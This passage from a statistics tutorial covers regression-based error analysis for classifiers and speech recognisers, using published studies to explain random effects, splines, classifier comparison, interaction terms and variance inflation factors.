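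Word error rate is usually calculated for a whole recording, so Goldwater and colleagues needed a way to assign errors to single words. They counted an error for each word that the system replaced or left out. When the system inserted a word that nobody had said, they split the error between the words on either side. The outcome in their regressions is 1 if a word had any part in an error, so a positive coefficient means more errors, the reverse of Monakhov's coding.

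The first analysis compared error rates for one feature at a time, using 71,579 words. The second fitted a joint regression for each system to the 60,618 words with the most reliable measurements. Each regression started with 44 parameters, including those for word probability, pitch, loudness, speaking rate and duration. Removing the terms that did not significantly improve the fit left 27 parameters for the SRI system and 29 for the Cambridge system.

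| Words | Error rate, SRI | Error rate, Cambridge | In the joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a repetition, as in the second "I" of "I I think" | 12.8% | 11.8% | No significant difference from other words |
| Earlier words of a repetition | 28.4% | 28.6% | More errors in both systems |
| Before a broken-off word | 32.2% | 29.2% | More errors in both systems |
| Before "um" or "uh" | 16.7% | 15.9% | More errors in both systems |
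| Spoken by men | 19.8% | 18.1% | Odds ratio 1.2 against women (SRI), not significant (Cambridge) |
| Spoken by women | 16.7% | 15.3% | |
| All words | 18.2% | 17.0% | |

Speakers tend to draw out words near repetitions and pauses, and both systems did better on words that lasted longer. As a result, the last word of a repetition seemed unusually easy to recognise when this feature was analysed alone, but the advantage disappeared once the regression included duration. Including duration also showed that words before "um" and "uh" were harder to recognise than other words of equal duration. Their longer duration had hidden this difficulty.

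Duration is probably a mediator. Repeating a word leads the speaker to draw it out, and the longer sound is easier to recognise. The joint regression therefore offers an explanation for the low error rate of 12.8%, rather than evidence that it was an illusion.

Adjusting for other features can also strengthen an association. When Goldwater and colleagues looked at word length alone, words with more sounds had only slightly fewer errors. Longer words take more time to say, which helps recognition, but they are also rarer, which harms it. After the researchers adjusted for duration and probability, longer words had a larger advantage.

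The gap in error rate between men and women is harder to interpret. Goldwater and colleagues conclude that disfluencies and duration account for much of it, because the joint regression for the SRI system gave an odds ratio of only 1.2 (p = .04). But the original error rates of 19.8% and 16.7% correspond to an odds ratio of 1.23, so the ratio hardly changed. Adding good predictors tends to push odds ratios away from 1, which may hide some shrinkage. The p-value changed far more, from below .0001 to .04, and much of that change probably has to do with the number of speakers.

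### Random effects for speakers and authors

The first p-value came from a test that randomly shuffled the words 10,000 times, treating each of the 71,579 words as an independent observation. But a speaker's sex is the same for every word they say, and some people are much harder to understand than others, so a few men who mumble could raise the error rate on thousands of words. For a comparison between men and women, the number of speakers, 144, matters more than the number of words.

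The joint regression accounts for this with a random effect, which gives each speaker their own baseline error rate. For a word spoken by speaker j, the equation is

log(p/(1−p)) = b0 + b1x1 + … + bkxk + uj

where uj is positive for speakers who are harder to recognise than the features predict and negative for those who are easier. The regression assumes that these values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and it estimates their variance. A separate coefficient for every speaker would take 143 parameters instead of one. It would also make the effect of sex impossible to estimate, because the speakers' own coefficients could absorb any difference between men and women.

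If all the words were independent, the standard error of the log odds ratio for sex would be about 0.02. The published odds ratio of 1.2 and p-value of .04 imply a standard error of about 0.09, more than four times as large. Ignoring which words came from the same speaker would have made the comparison look far more certain than it was.

The same applies to texts by one author. Suppose each author contributes m texts, and the correctness of two texts by the same author has a correlation of ρ. For a feature that is the same in all of an author's texts, such as the author's native language, the true variance of the estimate is about

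1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what an ordinary regression reports. With 20 texts per author and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the standard error should be 1.4 times as large. The problem is usually smaller for features that vary from text to text, such as length.

Monakhov's regression has no random effect for the account that posted each tweet. It used about 8,000 tweets from a pool of almost 4,000 accounts, so the omission may change the standard errors only slightly unless a few accounts wrote a large share of the tweets.

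Random effects also show how much the measured features leave unexplained. Goldwater and colleagues removed groups of terms from the full regression and recorded how far the log-likelihood fell. For the SRI system, it fell by 753 points without the speakers' baselines, by 664 without the two measures of word probability, and by 159 without the features for disfluency, sex, word class and position in a turn. Only removing the pitch, loudness, rate and duration features caused a larger drop than removing the speakers' baselines, at 834 points. Some speakers were therefore much harder to recognise for reasons that the study had not measured. The same speakers tended to be hard for both systems to recognise, with a correlation of 0.92 between the speakers' error rates in the two systems.

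A second random effect gave each of the 3,867 distinct words its own baseline. Some words had high values because of faults in the true labels. "Yup" and "yep" ranked highest for both systems, apparently because the transcribers and the recognisers spelled the word differently, and "theater" ranked high because the systems often wrote "theatre". Other difficult words sound similar to a word that fits the same sentences, such as "him" and "them" or "ask" and "asked". An analyst of text classifiers could use random effects for authors or topics in the same way to decide which texts to read.

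A random effect for each speaker's baseline still leaves each feature with the same coefficient for all speakers. When Goldwater and colleagues fitted separate regressions to two speakers, errors rose steeply with pitch for one and hardly at all for the other. A random slope can represent such differences by letting a coefficient vary between speakers. Goldwater and colleagues left random slopes out because their largest regression already took about an hour to fit.

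The usual random effect also assumes that speakers' baselines are unrelated to the other features. If people who are hard to understand also tend to speak fast, the coefficient for speaking rate will mix differences between people with the effect of one person speeding up. Adding each speaker's average rate as a predictor separates the two.

### Features whose effect bends

A straight line can miss a strong association completely. If a classifier is right on 85% of short texts, 95% of medium ones and 85% of long ones, and short and long texts are equally common, the best straight line through these figures is flat.

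Goldwater and colleagues dealt with this with restricted cubic splines. A cubic spline joins several curved pieces smoothly, and a restricted one is straight at both ends, where data are usually scarce. They allowed each curve to bend in only one direction, as a U or an arch does, which takes two coefficients per feature instead of one.

Allowing for curved relationships changed some of the conclusions. Average loudness was unrelated to errors in either system when modelled as a straight line, but it was a significant predictor when modelled as a curve, because words of extreme loudness were harder to recognise. Errors fell as words lasted longer, up to a point, and rose again for extremely long ones. Other features, such as word probability, had a curved relationship with errors when analysed alone but an almost straight one in the joint regression.

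The individual coefficients of a spline mean little on their own, so the analyst should plot the predicted log-odds or probability against the feature. Westreich and Greenland suspect that researchers avoid splines because they want one number per variable. That would be a poor reason to avoid them in an error regression, especially for confounders. If a straight line fits the effect of length poorly, some of that effect remains in the other coefficients.

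### Dense prose and long answers

A recent benchmark shows how adjustment can change the interpretation of a readability score. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,042 legal questions, 737 of which required a written answer. GPT-4.1 and GLM 5.2 (also one of the 15 models tested) compared each answer with an expert's and scored its correctness from 0 to 1.

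Manrique and colleagues attribute the apparent link between denser prose and more correct answers to answer length. Average answer length ranged from 72 words for Qwen2.5 72B to 150 for Claude Opus 4.5, and models with longer answers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.78. The readability formulas depend mostly on sentence length. After the researchers controlled for answer length, the correlation between readability and correctness was −0.31 (p = .27).

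With only 15 models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.31 runs from about −0.7 to 0.3, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial link with density.

The length measured here is that of the model's answer, which is part of the result. Models that know more law may write more, and the scoring method credits the additional correct statements, so controlling for answer length can remove part of what makes an answer good. An analyst also can't use answer length to predict errors before running the model. Question length is known beforehand, and a longer question may make the task harder.

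Among the 11,055 individual answers, the correlation between length and correctness was 0.21, with a p-value below 10^−100. That p-value is valid only if the answers are independent, but they come from 15 models answering the same 737 questions. A regression with random effects for model and question would give a more realistic p-value.

### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose an analyst fits the same error regression to two classifiers and finds a length coefficient of 1.0 for one and 0.6 for the other. The first classifier may depend more on length, but the difference may also come from influences the analyst didn't measure.

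Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, explains this by imagining a continuous score behind each yes-or-no outcome:

y* = a + β1x1 + σε

The outcome is 1 when y* is above zero. The term σε is the part of y* that the features do not explain, and σ sets its size. The outcomes are only ones and zeros, so they don't determine the scale of y*. Logistic regression therefore fixes the variance of the unexplained part at π²/3, or about 3.29. As a result, it estimates β1/σ, which shrinks as the unexplained variation grows.

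If the analyst leaves out a feature x2 that is unrelated to x1, the estimated coefficient is approximately

b1 = β1 × √3.29 / √(3.29 + β2² × var(x2))

Suppose length has a true coefficient of 1 for both classifiers, but the second also makes many errors on sarcastic texts, and the analyst has no measure of sarcasm. If sarcasm has a coefficient of 2 and a variance of 1, the formula gives a length coefficient of 0.67 for the second classifier. Mood's simulations with these values gave an average of 0.61. The classifiers would seem to respond differently to length, when the actual difference is in their response to sarcasm.

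The average marginal effect, which expresses a feature's effect as a change in probability, is much less sensitive to this problem. For a numerical feature, it equals the coefficient multiplied by the average of p(1 − p) over all texts. In one of Mood's artificial datasets, adding an unrelated second predictor raised the first predictor's coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01 but changed its average marginal effect only from 0.143 to 0.142. An ordinary linear regression on the ones and zeros also gave 0.143. The two methods also agreed in simulations where the outcome's overall probability ranged from 50% to 98%, which covers the accuracy of most useful classifiers.

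In 1999, the sociologist Paul Allison proposed a test meant to separate real differences in coefficients from differences in scale. According to Mood, testing a particular coefficient this way requires assuming that at least one other feature has the same true effect in both groups. An analyst comparing two classifiers will rarely have good grounds for that assumption.

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, argue that the problem is mostly imaginary. If the research question concerns the yes-or-no outcome itself, the hidden score is only a mathematical device, and its scale doesn't matter. In one of their examples, a treatment has an odds ratio of 2.00 among men and 2.00 among women, but 1.86 in the two groups combined. All three figures are correct because they describe different groups. Researchers who care about an underlying continuous quantity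 should measure it properly.

For classifiers, the hidden score that logistic regression assumes can often be measured. The margin, which is the log-odds that the classifier gives to the true label, is above zero exactly when a two-class classifier is right, so it can serve as that score. Linear regression on the margin avoids logistic regression's fixed error variance. However, some classifiers give more extreme probabilities than others, so their margins may still be on different scales.

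Kuha and Mills are right that an odds ratio can correctly describe each classifier's errors on a given set of texts. But a difference between two odds ratios doesn't show that length itself affects one classifier more than the other. Changes in probability also have a limitation, because they depend on how accurate each classifier is to begin with. Reporting both measures is therefore worthwhile.

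When both classifiers have processed the same texts, the analyst should also compare their results text by text. Many texts are easy or hard for both and reveal little about how the classifiers differ. The informative texts are those that only one classifier gets right. In an invented example, classifier A is right on 91% of 2,000 texts and classifier B on 89%.

| | Only A right | Only B right | Odds that A is the one that is right | A's accuracy minus B's |
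|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short texts | 90 | 30 | 3.0 | +6 points |
| 1,000 long texts | 30 | 50 | 0.6 | −2 points |

McNemar's test compares the 120 texts that only A gets right with the 80 that only B gets right, and gives a p-value of .005. A test that ignores the pairing gives .035. Manrique and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare language models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%, was significantly more accurate than every other model, but Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, at 86% to 87%, did not differ significantly from one another.

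A regression on the same informative texts shows where the classifiers differ. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer are aA + bAx + u for classifier A and aB + bBx + u for classifier B, where u is how easy the text is for both. If their errors are otherwise independent, then among the texts that exactly one of them gets right, the log-odds that it is A are

(aA − aB) + (bA − bB)x

The shared term u cancels, so the analyst doesn't need to measure everything that makes a text hard. In the example, the odds fall from 3.0 for short texts to 0.6 for long ones, where B does better. The odds ratio is 0.2, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.37. A weakness that only one classifier has, such as trouble with sarcasm, does not cancel and can distort this ratio. The accuracy differences in the last column avoid the problem of scale. A's accuracy minus B's is eight percentage points higher on short texts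 than on long ones, with an interval from about 5 to 11 points.

To use all the texts, the analyst can give each text one row per classifier and fit a single regression with a random effect for the text, a term for the classifier, and the product of that term with each feature. This also works for more than two classifiers. Manrique and colleagues applied item response theory, a related method from educational testing, to all 15 language models at once. The method estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. The estimated abilities ranked the models almost exactly as their accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.99. The estimates for individual questions were imprecise because each used only 15 answers.

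## Reading interaction terms

An equation with only main effects gives each feature the same slope in every text. A quotation would lower the log-odds of a right answer by the same amount in a long film review as in a short one. An interaction term lets the slope of one feature depend on the value of another. The product of a feature and the true label works the same way, but the coefficient is harder to interpret when both variables in the product are measured features.

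### The conditional slope

To let two features x and z interact, the analyst adds their product as another predictor:

log(p/(1−p)) = b0 + b1x + b2z + b3xz

If x rises by one unit and z stays the same, the term b1x grows by b1 and the term b3xz grows by b3z. The log-odds therefore change by

b1 + b3z

which is the conditional slope of x. By the same reasoning, the slope of z is b2 + b3x. The coefficient b3 is the amount by which either slope changes when the other feature rises by one unit, so the equation can't show which feature modifies the other.

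The coefficient b1 is the slope of x only where z is zero. Suppose that x is the number of negations in a text, z is its average sentence length in words, and the slope of x is 0.20 − 0.02z. The software prints 0.20 for negations, which is their slope in texts with an average of zero words per sentence. At an average of 20 words, the slope is −0.20, so the positive coefficient does not show that negations help the classifier on such texts.

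Centring solves this problem. If the analyst subtracts the mean m from z before forming the product, the coefficient for x becomes b1 + b3m, which is the slope for a text with an average z. In the example, the coefficient for negations becomes −0.20. Two analysts with the same data can therefore report coefficients with opposite signs without disagreeing. The product's coefficient stays at −0.02, and Mize (2019) points out in *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects* that centring doesn't change the predictions either.

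Each feature must also keep its own term in the equation. Without b1x, the slope of x would have to be zero wherever z is zero, and there is rarely a reason to assume that.

### Long tweets with rare words

Monakhov centred the features of the troll study because no tweet has zero words or an average word rank of zero. The final equation has one interaction term, the product of relative length and "unique words ratio", which is the average rank of a tweet's words and is high when they are rare. If u stands for this ratio, the slope of length is

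0.41 − 0.39u

For a tweet with fairly common words (u = −1), the slope for length is 0.80, so one more unit of length multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.23. For an average tweet (u = 0), the odds ratio is 1.51. For a tweet with fairly rare words (u = +1), it is 1.02, so length makes almost no difference. The slope reaches zero at u = 1.05, and above that value longer tweets are less likely to be classified correctly.

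Monakhov interprets the interaction to mean that as the unique words ratio increases, the odds of a right answer fall with every increase in length. This is true only when the ratio is above 1.05. Below that, greater length still raises the odds, but by less as the ratio rises.

The interaction also means that the slope of u depends on length. The slope is −3.12 − 0.39 times length, which gives an odds ratio of 0.07 for tweets one unit shorter than average and 0.03 for tweets one unit longer. Rare words are associated with many more errors at any length, and the association is somewhat stronger in long tweets.

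Part of the explanation may be that a tweet's average rank multiplied by its number of words is the sum of its words' ranks. If the average rank is 10,000, the sum is 70,000 for seven words and 140,000 for 14. A long tweet can have a high average rank only if it contains several rare words or a few extremely rare ones, which the network had seldom seen in training.

The slope at a given u has its own standard error:

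√(s1² + u²s3² + 2u × cov)

Here s1 and s3 are the standard errors of the coefficients for length and for the product, and cov is the covariance between the two estimates. The article gives 0.03 and 0.05 for the standard errors but doesn't report the covariance. If the covariance is zero, the slope at u = +1 has a standard error of 0.058 and a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13, so it is unclear whether length helps or harms at that point. The predictor that Monakhov built from the errors may also have distorted the product's coefficient, as it may have distorted the −3.12.

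### Log-odds or probability

Where length helps most depends on the scale. The table shows the effect of one more unit of length for an otherwise average tweet, first with the balanced sample's intercept of 0.38 and then with the corrected intercept of 2.70.

| Unique words ratio | Odds ratio for length | Balanced sample | Corrected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (common words) | 2.23 | 97.1% to 98.7% (+1.6 points) | 99.7% to 99.9% (+0.2 points) |
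| 0 (average) | 1.51 | 59.4% to 68.8% (+9.4 points) | 93.7% to 95.7% (+2.0 points) |
| +1 (rare words) | 1.02 | 6.1% to 6.2% (+0.1 points) | 39.7% to 40.1% (+0.5 points) |

Length has its largest effect on log-odds for tweets with common words, but its largest effect on probability is for average tweets, because the network already gets nearly all the tweets with common words right. The effect on probability also depends on the intercept. In the balanced sample, length adds 1.5 percentage points less for tweets with rare words than for tweets with common ones, but after the intercept correction it adds 0.3 points more.

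Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, drew economists' attention to this problem. They reviewed 72 economics articles with interaction terms in logistic and similar models and found that none had interpreted the coefficient correctly. The formula for logistic regression appears in a later article by Norton, Wang and Ai, *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*. The effect of x on the probability changes with z at the rate

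b3p(1−p) + (b1 + b3z)(b2 + b3x)p(1−p)(1−2p)

The first part comes from the product's coefficient. The second part comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens as the probability approaches 0 or 1. This second part is usually present even if b3 is zero. For the average tweet in the balanced sample, the two parts are −0.094 and +0.058, which add up to −0.036. With the corrected intercept, they are −0.023 and +0.066, which add up to +0.043. The interaction in probability changes sign even though b3 is the same, so a significance test for b3 does not test for an interaction in probability.

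Norton, Wang and Ai also object to calling e^b3 an odds ratio, because it is a ratio of two odds ratios. Monakhov's table lists 0.67 for the product under odds ratios, but it means that the odds ratio for length falls by about a third with each one-unit increase in u, for example from 2.23 to 1.51.

Mize argues that probability is the natural scale for a yes-or-no outcome, because the data consist of proportions. Of 53 articles with such interactions in the *American Sociological Review* between 2004 and 2016, 50 judged the interaction only by the product term's coefficient. In 2018 the journal's editors called the question settled and told authors not to judge interactions this way. Mize recommends second differences instead. For each of two groups of texts, the analyst computes the average change in probability when x increases by one unit, then tests whether the two changes are equal.

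Others reject the editors' rule. *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes*, a page of course notes, shows that "no interaction" has a different meaning on each scale. The notes use traffic stops in San Francisco, where police searched the cars of 1.95% of non-Black women, 3.83% of non-Black men, and 7.27% of Black women. If race and sex did not interact, the rate for Black men would be 9.2% on the scale of probability differences, 13.6% on the scale of odds ratios, and 14.2% on the scale of probability ratios. The actual rate was 15.6%, which is an interaction on all three scales. A rate of 12% would have been a positive interaction on the first scale and a negative one on the other two.

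The notes recommend thinking about interactions on the scale of the model that best describes the outcome. A companion page, *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities*, objects that under Mize's approach an interaction can be significant even when the product term's coefficient is zero.

In an error regression, the log-odds scale is safer for describing a pattern or comparing it between samples, because balancing the sample doesn't change the product's coefficient if the equation has the right form. But deciding which tweets a person should recheck requires probabilities, which must be calculated with the corrected intercept.

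### Whether the product term is necessary

The logistic curve produces interactions in probability even without a product term, so Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2010) questioned the usual practice of including one and testing its coefficient in *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models*. If an analyst expects length to matter less for easy texts only because their probability of being classified correctly is already close to 100%, a model without a product term can represent that.

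But such an equation can represent little else. If the product's coefficient in the troll study were zero and the others stayed the same, one more unit of length would add 0.1 points for tweets with common words, 2.0 for average tweets and 10.1 for tweets with rare words. Length would seem to help most where the network is weakest. With the product included, the gain for tweets with rare words is only 0.5 points. An analyst who left the product out might have expected a minimum length to greatly improve the results for these tweets.

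Rainey (2015) argues in *Compression and Conditional Effects* that leaving out the product term generally biases the analyst towards finding an interaction in probability, sometimes heavily, and that including it removes most of the bias. In the traffic-stop data, the gap in search rates between Black and other drivers was 6.0 percentage points larger for men than for women when the model had a product term, and 4.8 points larger when it did not. The model without the term would have produced a larger gap for men whatever the data looked like, because men and women start from different search rates. A model therefore needs a product term to be able to show that there is no interaction in probability.

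Romero (2014), in *Where do Moderation Terms Come from*, advises starting with the product term in the model and dropping it only if a likelihood-ratio test shows no significant loss of fit. This is sensible for a large test set, but less so when there are few errors, because the test then has little power.

### Interactions in the size of the error

The dispute over scales largely disappears when the outcome is a number, as in *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*. The study asked 2,170 people in Kenya to write about their health knowledge and their experiences with doctors, and used questionnaires to score each person from 0 to 1 on anxiety about visiting a doctor, trust in doctors, health literacy and health numeracy. Four BERT-type language models then predicted the scores from the texts.

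The outcome of each regression is the questionnaire score minus the model's prediction, so a positive coefficient means the model's scores are too low when a feature is present. The features record whether a text contains Sheng, words from a particular tribe's vocabulary, loanwords, or a mixture of languages. For each model and task, the researchers fitted one linear regression with the four features alone and another that added their six pairwise products. These are the main coefficients for anxiety, with standard errors in brackets.

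| Model | Sheng | Tribal vocabulary | Loanwords | Code-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | −0.13 (0.42) | 0.08 (0.02) | 0.34 (0.02) | 0.12 (0.04) |
| mBERT | −1.41 (0.43) | −0.26 (0.02) | 0.26 (0.02) | 0.12 (0.04) |
| SwahBERT | −1.37 (0.42) | −0.23 (0.02) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.14 (0.04) |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.10 (0.54) | 0.14 (0.03) | 0.46 (0.02) | 0.16 (0.05) |

All four models underestimated the anxiety of people who used loanwords. With tribal vocabulary, two models' scores were too low and two were too high.

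The sizes of the coefficients are hard to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 1, mBERT's typical error for anxiety was 0.23, so Sheng cannot have shifted it by 1.41. The researchers probably rescaled the errors, though the article doesn't mention it. AfriBERTa's standard errors for numeracy are about 20 times smaller than those of the other models, which suggests another scale. The signs and the ratios of coefficients to standard errors are more reliable.

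In a linear regression on two yes-or-no features and their product, the product's coefficient is the average error when both features are present, minus the average for each feature alone, plus the average when neither is present. Suppose a model's average error is 0.05 for texts with neither feature, 0.10 for texts with only loanwords, 0.08 for texts with only tribal vocabulary, and 0.25 for texts with both. The coefficient is 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.12, so the average error on texts with both features is 0.12 higher than the separate effects would predict. The coefficient is already in the units of the error, so it needs no conversion, and its interpretation does not depend on the intercept.

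However, a model can be wrong on every text with Sheng and still have an average signed error of zero. If its scores are 0.3 too high on half of those texts and 0.3 too low on the other half, the errors cancel and the coefficient is zero. The signed error also depends on the person's own anxiety score, so a model that gave everyone nearly the same score would seem to underestimate any group that is more anxious than average. The predictions of these four models had correlations of at most 0.16 with the anxiety scores, so part of each coefficient may reflect differences in anxiety between respondents.

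The article presents combinations of Sheng with tribal vocabulary and with loanwords as strong signs that a model's scores will be too low, especially for numeracy and anxiety. It shows the product coefficients only in a chart, without standard errors. The standard errors for Sheng are large because the data contain just 17 instances of it, compared with 2,819 loanwords. Even without products, the Sheng coefficient differed significantly from zero in only two of the 16 combinations of model and task. A product splits those few instances further. If they came from 17 texts and about half of these also contained a loanword, the standard error for the product would be roughly twice that for Sheng. The reported combinations are therefore worth testing on more texts but are not established.

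### Curves that look like interactions

A product term can be significant even if two features don't interact, because it can stand in for a curve. Matuschek and Kliegl (2017), in *On the ambiguity of interaction and nonlinear main effects*, demonstrate this with 5,000 artificial observations. The outcome is x² plus random noise, so the second feature, z, has no influence at all. But z is half x and half something unrelated, so the two features have a correlation of about 0.70. A linear regression on x, z and xz gives the product a coefficient of 0.96, which is 15 times its standard error. The reason is that

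xz = x(x/2 + v/2) = x²/2 + xv/2

where v is the unrelated part. The product contains the missing square.

Matuschek and Kliegl also reanalysed a survey of 7,748 young Americans. The years of education they expected to complete rose with each parent's education, and the product of the parents' education had a positive coefficient of 0.017, almost 12 times its standard error. When the regression included the square of each parent's education, the coefficient became −0.012 and was still significant. The interaction disappeared when the main effects could take any smooth shape.

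Error regressions are vulnerable to this because linguistic features are often correlated and often have nonlinear effects, as in Goldwater and colleagues' study of speech recognition. Monakhov's equation has no squared terms, so part of the −0.39 could reflect a nonlinear effect of length or word rank.

Adding the squares of both features is a simple first check, but it is sufficient only if the features are linearly related. A generalized additive model is more flexible because it estimates the shape of each effect from the data. Simonsohn recommends such models in *Interacting With Curves* (2024) and warns that, in realistic situations, the usual regression can find a nonexistent interaction 100% of the time. Matuschek and Kliegl note that statistics alone cannot always distinguish a curve from an interaction. Distinguishing them may require an experiment in which the two features vary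 independently.

The interaction may also be nonlinear. With a single product term, the slope of x has to change by the same amount for every unit of z. To check whether it does, the analyst can sort the texts into thirds by z and estimate the slope of x in each third. If the slopes are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the product's coefficient may be close to zero even though the slope of x depends strongly on z. The methods blog Data Colada objects that this check still assumes straight lines within each third, so it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If both features have only a few categories, the analyst can compare accuracy in every combination. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) notes that this becomes impractical with many features or continuous ones.

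Part of the disagreement about curves is over what an interaction is. *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (2025) replies to Simonsohn that his criticisms never clearly define the quantity the regression is supposed to estimate. Serrano-Serrat (2026), in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, separates two such quantities. An invented classifier can illustrate them. It gets 80% of texts right at 10 words, 90% at 20, 94% at 30 and 95% at 40, whether they are tweets or product reviews. The tweets have about 10 words and the reviews about 30. Ten more words would add 10 points for the tweets and one for the reviews, even though the two kinds of text gain equally when compared at the same length.

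An analyst needs the first comparison, in which length and text type interact, to find out which texts would benefit from a minimum length, and the second, in which they don't interact, to find out whether the classifier handles tweets differently. Serrano-Serrat shows that the two comparisons agree if the effect of length is linear or if both kinds of text have the same distribution of lengths.

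### Plotting the interaction

A plot is usually easier to read than the coefficients. For the troll study, the plot would use the corrected intercept and show the predicted probability of a right answer against tweet length, with separate lines for tweets with common, average and rare words. Each line should have a 95% interval, calculated in log-odds and then converted to probabilities so that it stays between 0 and 1.

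The lines should cover only values that occur together in the data. An average over four words varies about twice as much as an average over 16, so very high average ranks are mostly found in short tweets. The equation gives a prediction for a tweet of 30 very rare words, but the data may contain no similar tweets. Marking each text along the bottom of the chart makes such gaps visible.

Even a carefully calculated interval can be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the equation has the right form. In simulations where theory did not determine that form, Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2016), in *Bias and Overconfidence in Parametric Models of Interactive Processes*, found that many models produced intervals for the strength of an interaction that were far too narrow. It is therefore worth checking whether the pattern remains when the model includes squared terms or smooth curves.

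### How many errors an interaction requires

Suppose that a classifier has made E errors and many more correct predictions, and that two unrelated yes-or-no features each occur in half of the texts. One feature splits the errors into two groups of about E/2, so the standard error of its main effect, measured as a log odds ratio, is roughly √(2/E + 2/E) = √(4/E). The two features together split the errors into four groups of about E/4, so the standard error of their interaction is roughly √(16/E), which is twice as large. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect therefore takes about four times as many classifier errors.

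The analyst needs about 190 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 at the 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction of the same size, in which one odds ratio is 1.5 times the other, takes about 760 errors. Interactions are often weaker than main effects, and an interaction half as large on the log scale would take about 3,060. A classifier with 95% accuracy would have to label more than 60,000 texts to make that many errors.

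Interactions with rare features need even more errors. If the second feature occurs in a share q of the texts, the interaction needs 1/(q(1−q)) times as many errors as a main effect of the same size. This factor is 4 when the feature occurs in half of the texts and about 11 when it occurs in a tenth of them.

Ten features have 45 possible pairwise products, and two or three of these would be significant by chance at the 5% level. The analyst should therefore choose one or two products in advance, state the reason for choosing them, and treat any others as ideas to test on new texts.

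Monakhov's sample contained 4,000 errors, enough to estimate the product term's coefficient of −0.39 with a standard error of 0.05. With only 200 wrong and 200 right answers, the standard error would have been about 0.22 and the confidence interval would have run from −0.83 to 0.05, so the same interaction could have been mistaken for chance.

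## Checking for multicollinearity

Multicollinearity occurs when one feature can be largely computed from the others. The data then contain little information about that feature's own coefficient, which can remain uncertain even in a sample with thousands of errors. For example, if nearly all the long texts contain rare words and nearly all the short ones don't, only a few texts show how length relates to errors when word rarity stays the same.

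The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures the overlap for one predictor at a time. The analyst fits a linear regression with that predictor as the outcome and all the others as predictors, notes the share of variance they explain, R², and computes

VIF = 1/(1 − R²)

A predictor that is unrelated to the others has a VIF of 1. If the others account for 90% of its variance, its VIF is 10. For logistic regression, some software, including the R function Monakhov used, gives more weight to texts for which the classifier's correctness is hard to predict, but the VIF is interpreted the same way.

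### The cost in precision

O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, shows that in linear regression the variance of a coefficient b is

variance of b = VIF × σ²/S

where σ² is the variance of the outcome that the predictors leave unexplained, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the feature's values and their mean. The standard error is the square root of this variance, so it grows with the square root of the VIF. Roughly the same is true of logistic regression.

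| Variance shared with the other features | VIF | Standard error multiplied by | Errors needed to match 200 errors without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 400 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 800 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 20,000 |

The last column assumes that the number of right answers grows in proportion.

Suppose a balanced sample has 800 right and 800 wrong answers, and the analyst includes two standardised measures of how rare a text's words are. Their correlation is 0.95, so each has a VIF of 10.3, and each has a true coefficient of −0.20. The correlation raises their standard errors from about 0.05 to about 0.16, so an estimate of −0.20 is not significant for either measure. One sample might give estimates of −0.40 and 0.00, and another −0.05 and −0.35.

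The sum of the two coefficients is much more certain, with a standard error of 0.05, because many texts in the sample score high on both measures or low on both. A joint test, which compares the fit with and without the pair, would give a chi-squared statistic of about 62 and a p-value near 10⁻¹⁴. The analyst can therefore be sure that word rarity is associated with errors without knowing which measure captures it better.

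Multicollinearity also leaves predictions mostly unharmed. For a text one standard deviation above average on both measures, coefficients of −0.40 and 0.00 lower the log-odds by 0.40, and so do coefficients of −0.05 and −0.35. The predictions would differ only for texts that are high on one measure and low on the other, which are rare as long as new texts resemble the sample.

Overlap between two features does not affect the precision of the coefficient estimate for a third feature that is unrelated to both. An analyst studying negation who includes the two rarity measures only as possible confounders can ignore their VIFs and check the VIF for negation.

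### Why features of texts overlap

Many linguistic features summarize the same words in different ways. For example, a word's frequency determines its rank, and according to Zipf's law, frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by rank. The logarithm of frequency therefore falls nearly linearly as the logarithm of rank rises, so averaging both logarithms would measure almost the same thing twice. Monakhov averaged the raw values, which overlap less.

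Many other measures depend on length. The type-token ratio falls as a text grows, and most readability formulas include sentence length. Monakhov's "cross-tweet words representation" rises with the share of words that appear only in the right answers or only in the wrong ones. These words are mostly rare, so the score also overlaps with average rank.

The overlap is complete if a regression includes the Flesch-Kincaid grade and both of its components, words per sentence and syllables per word. R² is then 1, the VIF is infinite, and no unique set of coefficients exists. R drops one of the three variables and prints "NA" for its coefficient.

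A table of pairwise correlations can miss this kind of overlap. If two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their sum has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of them, even though the two together determine it exactly. The VIF detects this because it uses all the other predictors at once.

### Overlap created by product terms

An interaction term can have an enormous VIF even if the two features are unrelated. Suppose x and z are independent, each with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. If u and v are their distances from the mean, the product is

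xz = (10 + u)(10 + v) = 100 + 10u + 10v + uv

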